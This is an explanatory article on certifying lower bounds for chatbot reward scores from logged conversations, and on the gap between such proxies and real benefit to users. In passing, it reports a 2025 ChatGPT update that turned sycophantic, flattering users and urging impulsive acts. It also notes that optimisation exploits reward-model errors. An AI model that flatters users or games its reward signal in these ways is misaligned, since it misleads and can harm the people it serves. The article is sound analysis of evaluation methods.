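# Certified lower bounds on chatbot reward scores and the benefit users actually get

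## Judging a new chatbot from old conversations

Before replacing a chatbot's model, as they often do, companies want evidence that the new version will do at least as well as the old one. They can test the new version directly by letting people talk to it, or indirectly through off-policy evaluation, which uses the old version's conversations to estimate how the new one would score. Under suitable assumptions, a developer can turn this estimate into a certificate: a lower bound on the new chatbot's average score, or on its gain over the old one, that holds with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Researchers call it safe policy improvement when a developer switches only with such a certificate.

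The score is usually something easy to record, such as a thumbs-up, a return visit or the output of a model that predicts how people will react. It is a proxy for whether the conversation benefited the user, which the developer would like to know but cannot easily measure.

### Policies and sessions

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the scores its actions earn. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of the whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Two chatbots that usually write similar replies can therefore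 still be different policies, because they can give the same reply different probabilities.

A session is one whole conversation. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, write it as a sequence: the user opens with a message $e_0$, the chatbot replies with $a_1$, the user answers with $e_1$, and so on until the chatbot's last reply, $a_T$. The situation $s_t$ at turn $t$ is everything that came before the reply $a_t$. A score $R$ between 0 and 1 arrives at the end. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then its average score,

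$$\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[R(s_T,a_T)],$$

where the average runs over the opening messages that users bring, the replies that $\pi$ produces and the ways in which users respond. The users' responses cause much of the trouble. A different reply draws a different response, and the rest of the session then goes somewhere that the old transcript does not show.

Singh, Kearns and colleagues built NJFun, a telephone service that helped people find things to do in New Jersey, at AT&T Labs (*Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System*, 2000). In one very short session, a caller asks which wineries in Lambertville are open in the morning. The system checks that the caller means Lambertville, and the caller says yes. The system then names a winery near the town and asks for a rating of "good", "so-so" or "bad", and the caller says "good". A policy that skipped the check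 would have made the call shorter, but it would have risked searching for the wrong town if the speech recogniser had misheard. We cannot tell from the recording how the caller would have rated the result under that policy. The caller also gave the rating before they could have visited the winery.

### Why developers work from logs

Testing chatbots on people is slow. To compare 24 versions of a flight-booking agent on one task, Jiang and colleagues had 20 people talk to each version five times, for a total of 2,400 conversations. NJFun could choose between ways of asking and confirming at only a few points, yet those choices combined into about $2^{42}$ distinct policies, or roughly four trillion, and no one could try more than a handful of them on callers.

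A live test also gives some users a version whose behaviour nobody has yet seen at scale, so developers tend to test in stages. Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) did this with a Google Assistant bot that talks about animals, described in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*. They first estimated the value of most candidate versions from existing conversations, then had human raters hold 200 conversations with each, and finally ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new or old version.

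The raters' scores were a poor predictor of how users responded. On a scale from −3 to 7, the raters gave their highest average, 6.53, to a version that did slightly worse than the existing bot in the live test. Its conversations were no longer than the existing bot's, and explicit negative feedback rose by 27 percent. The version with the raters' lowest average, 5.17, did best with users. Its conversations ran about 30 percent longer, and users thanked it more often and told it to stop less often. They also turned down its suggestions more than twice as often, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the bot making more suggestions. The logged conversations in this project came from about a dozen paid evaluators, so an estimate based on them concerns the scores that similar evaluators would give.

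Logs of real use avoid that problem, and the largest developers have many of them. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a candidate model write the next reply, and used automated graders to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. Some forecasts missed, including one for a misbehaviour that turned out to be 21 times more common than predicted. The method suits faults that a grader can spot in the text of a single reply, but it doesn't show how a user would react, because the simulated conversation ends with that reply.

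### Reward models and preference training

A reward model fills that gap with a prediction. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number; the network is usually itself a language model with a changed output. To train one, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The common way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, under which the probability that a person prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ for the prompt $x$ is

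$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means that about 88 percent of choices should go to the higher-scoring reply. Training adjusts $r$ until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and nothing in it refers to what happened to anyone after they read the reply.

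Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses such a model to shape a chatbot. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then let the language model write replies and adjust it so that replies with high scores become more likely. The last step carries a brake. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the chatbot should improve by the reward model's score without drifting too far from the model it started as. Developers usually write this as maximising

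$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The brake is there because hard optimisation finds the places where the reward model is wrong. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A developer who also judges the finished chatbot by the reward model is using one proxy twice, for training and for the exam.

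### How off-policy evaluation came to dialogue

NJFun was an early system that learned from logged conversations. Singh et al. let it choose at random among sensible options while 54 coworkers made 311 calls. From the recordings, they estimated how callers respond to each option in each situation and computed the policy that should complete the most tasks. The evidence that this policy worked still came from a live test with 21 other people, in which the completion rate rose from 52 to 63 percent. The random choices mattered because they put the behaviour that the learned policy would later show into the logs, a property usually called overlap.

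Off-policy evaluation proper is meant to avoid the live test. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) frames it as a counterfactual question about what would have happened if the new policy had been running instead of the logging policy, which produced the logged sessions. The standard method reweights those sessions so that the ones the new policy would have produced more often count for more.

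In open dialogue, nobody could write down the probabilities behind the logged behaviour, because it came from people or from a mixture of complex systems. ENIGMA, a method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the weights directly from the data without these probabilities. For each of the 24 flight-booking agents, it predicted the human scores from conversations with the other 23. Its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.96 on average, against 0.73 for the older approach of letting the agent talk to a simulated customer. Telling good agents from slightly better ones is harder, and among the stronger agents alone the correlations were 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for the older approach. ENIGMA depended heavily on overlap between the log and the agent under evaluation, though. On small talk, its average correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.65 when the log no longer contained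 similar agents.

A year later, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) took a related approach in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a critic, a network that predicts from any point in a conversation how likely it is to end in success, on a fixed collection of conversations between people, one of whom played the booking system. The critic's estimates correlated at about 0.76 with the success that paid users reported, while the field's standard success measure correlated negatively, at −0.46. The trial with people covered only four systems, so these correlations deserve little weight. In retrospect, the more interesting part of the paper is a suggestion near the end that chatbots could be evaluated in the same way with a corpus labelled only by how engaged the users were.

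Current work has moved on to large language models, where overlap is worse. Small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a long reply, until the new model would almost never write the logged replies. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, address this by matching replies on meaning instead of exact wording. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a learned model to simulate the sessions the new policy would have had.

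### Three quantities

The correlations in this literature show that the estimates rank chatbots in roughly the right order. They don't limit how wrong the estimate for a particular chatbot may be, and a developer needs such a limit before releasing that chatbot.

The estimated proxy score, $\hat V(\pi)$, is the number that a developer computes from the log. The true average proxy score, $V(\pi)$, is what the new chatbot would average if it ran for an unlimited number of sessions with the same population of users. User benefit, $B(\pi)$, is how well those sessions serve the users, on one of several competing definitions. A certificate deals with the gap between $\hat V$ and $V$. From the log it computes a number $L$ such that

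$$\Pr\,[\,V(\pi)\ge L\,]\ge 1-\delta,$$

with $\delta$ the accepted risk of error, 0.05 for a 95 percent certificate. $B$ appears nowhere in the statement. More data brings $\hat V$ closer to $V$ and leaves the distance between $V$ and $B$ exactly where it was.

The field's terms make it easy to confuse annotators' labels with benefit to users. Xiang and colleagues treat human annotators' labels as the "ground truth" and use them to correct cheap scores from an AI judge. The "true value" of a policy is therefore the average label it would earn. That may be good enough for benchmarking, but when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, an annotator's opinion of the answer is another proxy for how much it helps that person.

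An average score can also rise while some users do worse. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used logs from a health-coaching chatbot to estimate what would happen if it used a tool, such as a web search or a calculation, at every turn. The estimated combined score was 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using a tool. Yet estimated satisfaction fell in three of the four user groups, most of all among people who knew little about health but were confident in their own abilities. The pilot had seven participants, fewer than two per group on average, so it illustrates how an average can rise while most groups do worse, but it is weak evidence about health coaching.

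The clearest case of a gap between $V$ and $B$ involved no off-policy estimation. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 looked good in most of the company's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI published no measurements of harm, so the company's own judgement is the only basis for saying that users were worse off. The A/B test sampled users' reactions directly, so a valid certificate on those reactions could only have confirmed that people liked the update. Under what conditions does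 a proven gain in a proxy score imply a gain for users?

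## What a certified lower bound states and what it assumes

To compute a certificate, a developer reweights the logged scores to represent the new policy, subtracts a margin for sampling error, and compares the result with the baseline. The calculation is short, and most of what can go wrong lies in the assumptions needed to apply it to a chatbot.

### Reweighting the log

Suppose that in some situation the logging policy asks a clarifying question 10 percent of the time, and the new policy would ask it 30 percent of the time. Sessions with the question are then three times rarer in the log than they would be under the new policy, so each of them should count three times. A session with a reply that the new policy would give half as often should count half. Over a whole session $\tau$ with $T$ replies, these ratios multiply into the importance weight

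$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ the logging policy.

The probability of a session is a product of three things: how likely the opening message is, how likely the chatbot's replies are, and how likely the user's responses to them are. Only the replies depend on the policy. When we divide the session's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\mu$, everything to do with the user cancels and $w$ is what remains. The average weighted score under the logging policy is therefore

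$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[wR]=\sum_\tau P_\mu(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)R(\tau)=V(\pi).$$

The method's main attraction is that the developer doesn't need a model of how people respond. The estimate $\hat V$ is the average of $wR$ over the $n$ logged sessions.

### Subtracting a margin

Another month might have brought luckier or unluckier sessions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, dealt with this by applying concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from the true mean. The simplest is Hoeffding's, from 1963. If every weighted score lies between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

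$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Four times as many sessions halve the margin. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent widens it by only about half. The margin can widen much more because of $b$, the largest value a weighted score could take, even if no score in the log comes near it. For a plain thumbs-up $b$ is 1, but for a weighted one it is the largest possible weight.

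The stated probability is a property of the procedure. If a developer repeated the procedure on many fresh logs, the bound would exceed the true value at most a fraction $\delta$ of the time. The developer cannot tell whether the bound from the present log is one of those that are too high.

Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the scores vary wildly or hardly at all. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that uses the sample variance $S^2$ of the observed values:

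$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V-\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The range $b$ now shrinks with $n$ instead of with its square root, so it matters much less in a large log.

A very large maximum possible score can make a lower bound useless. Thomas and colleagues tested Hoeffding's inequality and Maurer and Pontil's on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Over 100,000 simulated runs of 20 steps each, the average weighted score was 0.191. The largest weighted score they observed was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. The quantity being bounded cannot be negative, yet Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95 percent lower bound of −5,831,000, and Maurer and Pontil's gave −129,703.

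To fix this, they capped every weighted score at a threshold $c$, which replaces $b$ in the formula. Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so they set aside a twentieth of the runs to choose it. A threshold of around 100 gave a useful lower bound of 0.154.

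### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has 10,000 sessions, each with an approval score of 0 or 1. The old chatbot averages 0.60, and the weighted estimate for the new one is 0.70. We assume no weight exceeds 5.

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (de Rijke, Jagerman and Markov, 2020) gives a decision rule for systems such as search engines that we can also use here. We switch to the new policy only when its lower bound is at least as high as the old policy's upper bound. The probability that at least one bound fails is no greater than the sum of their error probabilities, so for 95 percent confidence overall, we allow each bound a 2.5 percent error probability.

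The margin for the old chatbot is $\sqrt{\ln 40/20{,}000}\approx 0.0136$, so its upper bound is about 0.614. The margin for the new one is five times as wide, about 0.068, so its lower bound is about 0.632. The rule allows the switch, with a certified gain of about 0.018, or 18 more approvals per thousand sessions. The margins remove more than four fifths of the estimated gain of 0.10. With the same averages but fewer than about 6,600 sessions, the developer could not have certified any gain.

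Better inequalities recover some of the loss. If the weighted scores have a sample variance of 1, Maurer and Pontil's bound certifies a score of at least 0.665 for the new chatbot. With the largest variance that these numbers permit, about 3, the bound is still 0.644. The developer can also bound the gain directly. Each session contributes $(w-1)R$, which lies between −1 and 4 and averages 0.10. One application of Hoeffding's inequality at 5 percent certifies a gain of 0.039, twice what comparing two separate bounds gives. These calculations don't depend on what the score measures, so a developer could also run them on task success or a rate of harm.

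In practice such rules approve bad policies less often than their error limit allows. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) presents an algorithm that either returns a policy it can certify against a chosen floor or reports "No Solution Found". With the error limit set at 5 percent, the algorithm never approved a bad policy in two of the three simulated test problems, and did so less than 0.6 percent of the time in the third. The paper also tests versions that replace the strict inequalities with a t-test or with bootstrapping, which resamples the log to see how much the average moves. Both needed less data, but their stated error rates are only approximate.

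### Long conversations

The result in this example depends heavily on the cap of 5. Suppose instead that the two policies differ modestly, with the new one up to 1.2 times as likely as the old one to give the logged reply at each turn. Over 20 turns, the weight can reach $1.2^{20}\approx 38$. Hoeffding's margin then grows to 0.52, and the lower bound falls to 0.18, far below the old chatbot's 0.60. To restore the original margin, the developer would need almost 60 times as many sessions, close to 590,000. At 40 turns, the weight can reach about 1,470, and the margin is 20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

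A ratio of 1.2 per turn is also generous. For a 200-token reply, it means the two models differ by less than 0.1 percent per token on average. If they differed by 1 percent per token in the same direction, the ratio would be about 7 for one reply and about $2\times10^{17}$ for twenty.

The developer could cap the weights at 5 anyway. The bound would stay valid, but the cap would reduce the weight of the sessions that look most like the new policy, which would lower the estimate of 0.70. Weights average 1 under the logging policy, so when a few are enormous, nearly all the others must be close to zero, and only a handful of sessions in a log of 10,000 may have much effect on the estimate.

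An advertising study by Thomas and colleagues shows how much data a certified bound can require even in an easier setting. They trained a simulator on data from a large company's website, where the policy chose between only two classes of advertisement, 20 times per visitor. In the simulator, the new policy got 0.086 clicks per visitor, compared with 0.0765 for the old one. After 2 million simulated visitors, the 95 percent lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, which certified about a twentieth of the true gain. After 5 million, it was 0.0803. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality never rose above −22.

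Some of this waste is specific to importance weighting. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) showed that, for single decisions, the error of the weighted estimate contains a term that the best possible method avoids. For example, if every session in the log scored 1, the new policy would also score 1, but the weighted estimate would still vary from sample to sample because the weights in a sample rarely average exactly 1.

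Doubly robust estimates remove much of that wobble. In the version that Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, describe, the developer first trains a model $\hat g$ to predict the score and applies it to replies from the new policy. The log then serves to correct the model's mistakes:

$$\hat V_{DR}=\text{average of }\hat g\text{ over new replies}\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(R_i-\hat g_i).$$

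The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the prediction model or the weights are right. When $\hat g$ predicts well, the weights multiply small errors instead of whole scores, so the variance falls. The certificate improves less than the estimate because the weights are as large as before, and the range $b$ does not shrink unless the developer can guarantee in advance that the prediction errors are small. Some of the corrections are also negative, and trimming large negative values would raise the average and invalidate a lower bound.

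Another part of the difficulty remains whichever method a developer uses. *The Certification Exponent* (2026), on certifying a new dialogue policy from the deployed one's logs, cites recent proofs that the number of sessions needed for evaluation can grow exponentially with their length when the logging policy's choices depend on the conversation so far, as a chatbot's do. These are worst cases. A particular pair of chatbots may be much easier to compare, but a developer can't count on that in advance.

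### Staying close to the old policy

A developer can avoid having to estimate an arbitrary new policy by building one that departs from the old policy only where the log has plenty of data. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) count how often each action occurs in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. Everywhere else, it can be set to whatever looks best in the data. They prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the new policy is at most $\zeta$ worse than the old one, where $\zeta$ is a small allowance that shrinks as the threshold rises.

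The guarantee scales much better with horizon length than importance weighting does, roughly linearly instead of exponentially. In a benchmark of small simulated problems, the method was safer than its rivals and performed better on average. The comparison used Thomas and colleagues' method at the setting that suited it best, an accepted error of 90 percent, presumably because it seldom approved any change at stricter settings.

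Laroche and colleagues mention dialogue as an application. The counts are easy to collect for a system like NJFun, which has a few dozen situations and a couple of options in each. In open conversation, hardly any situation occurs twice, so every count would fall below the threshold and the method would return the old chatbot unchanged. Their neural-network variant replaces exact counts with estimates of how familiar a situation is. It worked on a navigation task, but the theorem covers only problems with a finite list of situations.

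### What the developer has to assume

All of these bounds are theorems, so a certificate can be false only through bad luck, which has probability at most $\delta$, or because a premise does not hold. Computing the weights, for example, requires knowing the probability that each policy gave to each logged reply. A company that runs its own models can record these probabilities, but must do so for the exact model, instructions and sampling settings in use at the time. Xiang and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot get them because many models are available only through an interface that returns text. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* treats the logging policy as unknown, since a log may mix several models, prompts and versions.

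Developers can estimate missing probabilities, but the errors multiply across turns, just as the ratios do. If each estimate is 5 percent too low, the weight of a 20-turn session is 2.8 times too large. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that baseline bootstrapping keeps a safety bound when the baseline's probabilities are estimated from the data, but again only for a finite list of situations.

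The lower bound can stay valid even when overlap fails. If the old chatbot never gives a reply that the new one would give, the log holds no evidence about that reply, and the weighted estimate counts its score as zero. Thomas and colleagues show that the estimate then errs downwards and the bound still holds, as long as scores cannot be negative. The missing evidence can keep the developer from certifying a good policy, but it doesn't lead them to certify a bad one. With a harm rate, however, counting unseen harmful replies as zero makes the new chatbot look safer than it is.

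With free text, overlap is usually poor. Li and colleagues prove that when the number of possible actions exceeds the square of the number of observations, every estimator has a large error on some problems. For 10,000 sessions, that threshold is 100 million possible replies, and there are far more possible short paragraphs than that. The theorem treats replies as unrelated to each other. To do better, a developer must assume that similar replies earn similar scores.

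Xiang and colleagues' method, OTROPE, rests on this assumption. It represents every reply as a point in a space where distance reflects difference in meaning. It then weights the old, human-labelled replies to resemble the new chatbot's replies as closely as possible, measured by how far the old points would have to move to cover the new ones. These weights replace the probability ratios in the doubly robust formula. In a simulation with weak overlap, nearly all the ordinary ratios were close to zero and the correction almost vanished, while OTROPE had the smallest average error of the methods compared. Xiang and colleagues prove that its estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate, if either the weights or the score predictor approach their own true values. This is weaker than a certificate, which needs an error margin for the particular log being used. OTROPE can also overlook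 important differences that its distance measure doesn't capture, since two answers that differ only in the dose of a drug may be very close together.

When users pick their own chatbot, even a very large log can give a misleading comparison. Suppose two chatbots are equally good. Half of the users are easily pleased and approve of 80 percent of their sessions with either one, while the other half approve of 60 percent. If easily pleased users choose chatbot B four times out of five, and the others choose it one time in five, then B averages 0.76 in the log and A averages 0.64. With half a million sessions each, Hoeffding's inequality would give a certified lower bound of about 0.116 on B's advantage, even though the true advantage is zero. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that something about the users affects both which chatbot they get and how they rate it.

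Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, work out what it takes to repair such a comparison. They combine the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random and with a replay that runs each candidate model on stored prompts. From the experiment the developer learns $r^*(x,m)$, the average rating of an output $m$ to a prompt $x$ when users had no say in the model. The replay supplies the outputs that model $a$ would produce, and the model's value on that prompt is

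$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim a(x)}\,[\,r^*(x,m)\,].$$

The large log does not appear in the formula. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay suffice, and the log can only reduce the estimation error. They compared six ways of using the log, and none was best everywhere. Their theorem also requires that the user's hidden traits do not influence the output once the prompt is fixed. This is reasonable for a single summary or piece of code. In a conversation, the user's second message reflects who they are and shapes the next reply, and Jin and Syrgkanis state that the assumption generally fails there.

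When a company serves everyone the same model, model choice can't confound the ratings, but the ratings still come only from users who choose to give them. If pleased users rate more often than annoyed ones, the certified bound gives pleased users too much weight.

The users must also stay the same and respond in the same way. Thomas and colleagues note that their guarantees become approximate when users change, and that advertisers often retrain their policies every day for this reason. A chatbot's log goes out of date when a new group of users arrives, when a competitor changes what people expect, or when the new chatbot alters users' habits. The concentration inequalities also require independent sessions, and one person's sessions are not independent. If the 10,000 sessions in the worked example came from 500 people who each gave the same weighted score 20 times, the log would hold only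 500 independent values, and the lower bound would drop from 0.632 to about 0.40.

Finally, the bound assumes that the candidate was not chosen using the same data that certify it. A developer who tries many versions on one log and keeps the best has probably picked one whose score on that log is too high by chance. For a fixed list of $K$ candidates, Maurer and Pontil correct for this by replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(K/\delta)$ in Hoeffding's margin. In the worked example, the certificate still holds after correcting for a choice among nine versions. But with 24 versions, the number in Jiang and colleagues' flight-booking study, the lower bound would be 0.607, below the old chatbot's upper bound of 0.614. *StepCOPS* (2026) applies closed testing, a standard way to correct for many comparisons, to the choice among language-model policies.

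Training a policy on the log is worse, because training searches through an enormous number of candidates. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the data to find one candidate and save the rest for a single test. As printed, the algorithm of de Rijke and colleagues uses the same growing log to update the new policy and to compute its bound, and their proof of safety does not account for this reuse.

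The bound on the chance of error also grows with repeated use. Thomas and colleagues first wrote that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$. Thomas's *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$. A company that certifies a release every month at 95 percent confidence is therefore guaranteed only that the chance of at least one bad release in a year is at most 60 percent.

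A similar problem arises when a team recomputes the bound every day and stops as soon as it looks good, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for a number of sessions fixed in advance. *The Certification Exponent* describes a method that avoids this problem. The developer imagines a gambler who bets on each new session that the new policy is better, at odds that give the gambler no expected profit if it isn't. In that case, a gambler who starts with one coin has at most a 5 percent chance of ever holding 20, so the developer can stop whenever the gambler reaches 20 and claim with 95 percent confidence that the new policy is better. The method needs the logging policy's exact probabilities, because they set the odds.

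### A pilot with real users

No study described so far presents a certificate for a chatbot in public use. The certified gains come from simulated cars and simulated website visitors. The health-coaching pilot by Ozolcer and Bae comes closer because it applied off-policy evaluation to a chatbot's real conversations, but its details show that such data are far from supporting a certificate.

Seven students held 23 sessions with the coach and rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars. Ozolcer and Bae kept the language model fixed and evaluated two choices made at each turn: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. That makes eight possible actions instead of countless possible replies, and they evaluated each turn separately instead of multiplying ratios over a session. As a result, few weights were very large, and the cap of 50 affected at most 0.29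 percent of them.

The other premises had weaker support. The coach had not recorded the probabilities of its choices, so the researchers reconstructed them with classifiers, whose predicted probabilities for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. Users left a fifth of the replies unrated, and which ones they skipped was partly predictable, so the analysis also had to correct for the missing ratings.

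Ozolcer and Bae report bootstrapped 95 percent intervals, which are approximate, particularly with 23 sessions. The interval for the combined score runs from 0.001 to 0.524 for always using a tool and from −0.045 to 0.198 for never using one. The estimate for always using a tool is about seven times as high, but switching to it would fail the rule of de Rijke and colleagues because its lower bound, 0.001, is well below the upper bound for never using one, 0.198.

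The ranking also depended on the formula for the score. Ozolcer and Bae report user satisfaction separately from an objective score, which combines whether the tools worked with a small engagement signal. Always using a tool scored slightly lower on satisfaction and clearly lower on the objective score, at 0.229 against 0.328. It came out ahead only on the combined score, which weights the parts differently for users with high and low health literacy and uses two estimators. A larger pilot would have narrowed the intervals, but the developer would still have to choose which of these scores to certify.

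## The scores that get certified: reactions, engagement and reward models

Developers can base the score they certify on users' reactions, records of what users did, surveys, or a model that grades the conversation. Each proxy leaves out something about how the conversation went.

### Reactions

A user gives an explicit reaction by pressing a button, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, on a particular reply. Users usually do this before they have acted on the answer, so the reaction can't reflect whether the advice worked. Most replies get no reaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a chat assistant for programmers whose users rated about 0.6 percent of replies, spread over 2 percent of conversations.

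Missing reactions are hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying a reply, which developers sometimes count as approval. A satisfied user may have no reason to copy anything, and people rarely do in open conversation. A developer who records a missing reaction as zero is therefore partly measuring how often the chatbot gives the kind of reply that people react to.

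Reading the user's next message fills some of the gaps. About 67 percent of conversations with the programmers' assistant had one, because the user wrote more than once. However, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback to improve a model helped with short benchmark questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Reactions can also depend on things other than the answer. In the health-coaching pilot by Ozolcer and Bae, replies that arrived within 10 seconds averaged 4.25 stars, and those that took more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98.

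### Engagement

Behavioural engagement is what users do, as recorded in the company's server logs. *SkillChain* (2026), a paper on a shopping assistant, defines dwell time as the average number of seconds users spend on the reply page per session, and return rate as the share of users who come back within a set period, such as seven days. Session length is usually counted in messages or minutes, and some developers have trained chatbots to increase it. Chai Research, which runs a social chat app, reported in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) that a reward model predicting whether the user would continue lengthened conversations much more than one predicting whether the user would ask for a different reply.

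Everyone who opens the app produces engagement records, so the records include users who never give feedback. However, they don't show why users behave as they do. Someone who gets a train time in one message and leaves counts as less engaged than someone who needs ten messages to get it.

Engagement is also hard to certify. Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded range, but session length has no maximum, so the developer must cap it or turn it into a yes-or-no question. Whether someone returns within a week is measured per user, so the log contains one value for each user, however many sessions they had. If the new chatbot would have served that user all week, the importance weight must also account for every reply they received.

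### Surveys, judges and reward models

In a satisfaction survey, the user rates the whole session after it ends. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer-service conversations at a consumer-goods company, of which only 537 ended with a rating. They used a language model to predict satisfaction from every transcript. Its average prediction was 3.62 out of 5 for customers who had answered the survey and 2.91 for those who hadn't. This suggests that the survey probably overstates satisfaction. However, Hong and Potteiger could check the predictions only against customers who answered, and their company sells this kind of analysis.

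The model in that study was a judge, which is a general language model that grades a transcript by following written instructions. A judge can score every conversation, including simulated ones with a chatbot that no user has tried, but its only evidence is the text. The scores from Hong and Potteiger's judge correlated at 0.65 with the ratings customers gave in the chat. It scored 39 sessions at least two points too high, and in 23 of them the assistant had been fluent and courteous but had not finished the customer's task. Four judges did much worse in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), where they tried to predict which parts of a personalised research tool's output its users would dislike. They did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

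A reward model can also score a reply before any user has seen it, but its scores miss whatever its training labels leave out, whether those labels come from paid annotators or from users' reactions. For example, if annotators never check the facts in a reply, a model trained on their choices is unlikely to learn to reward accuracy.

### Checking one proxy against another

Developers rarely have a measure of benefit to check these scores against, so they check a cheap score against a more expensive one. They may trust a judge because it agrees with people's ratings, a reward model because it predicts reactions, and reactions because the users who give them tend to come back. This produces a chain of proxies in which each link can look sound while the two ends have little to do with each other. If one score correlates with a second at $r_1$, and the second with a third at $r_2$, the correlation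 between the first and the third can be as low as

$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

If two variables each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third, their correlation with each other can be as low as −0.02. When both correlations with the third variable are positive, the two variables are guaranteed to correlate positively with each other only if the squares of those correlations add up to more than 1.

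*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study at Amazon, found that people's ratings of chatbot conversations did not track whether the chatbot had done what the customer asked. Chatbots handled shop and airline requests from simulated customers, and an automatic check established whether each request had been carried out. Three people then rated 150 of the transcripts. Scores from two language-model judges correlated with these ratings at 0.85 and 0.83, so the judges were valid by the usual standard. But the ratings themselves correlated with success at −0.15. Of the conversations that the raters found satisfactory, 57.5 percent had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3 percent). One limitation is that the raters were not the customers. A real customer would eventually notice that a refund had not arrived, but perhaps only after giving the conversation a thumbs-up.

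Judges did better when they could see the customer's goal and the actions the chatbot had taken. Of the conversations that such a judge accepted, 20 percent had failed, compared with 40 percent of all the conversations it graded. It also ranked 25 chatbot configurations in nearly the same order as the automatic check, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two configurations had similar success rates, it ranked the worse one higher 31 percent of the time. Developers choosing between a chatbot and its successor will often be comparing versions with success rates about that close.

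### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

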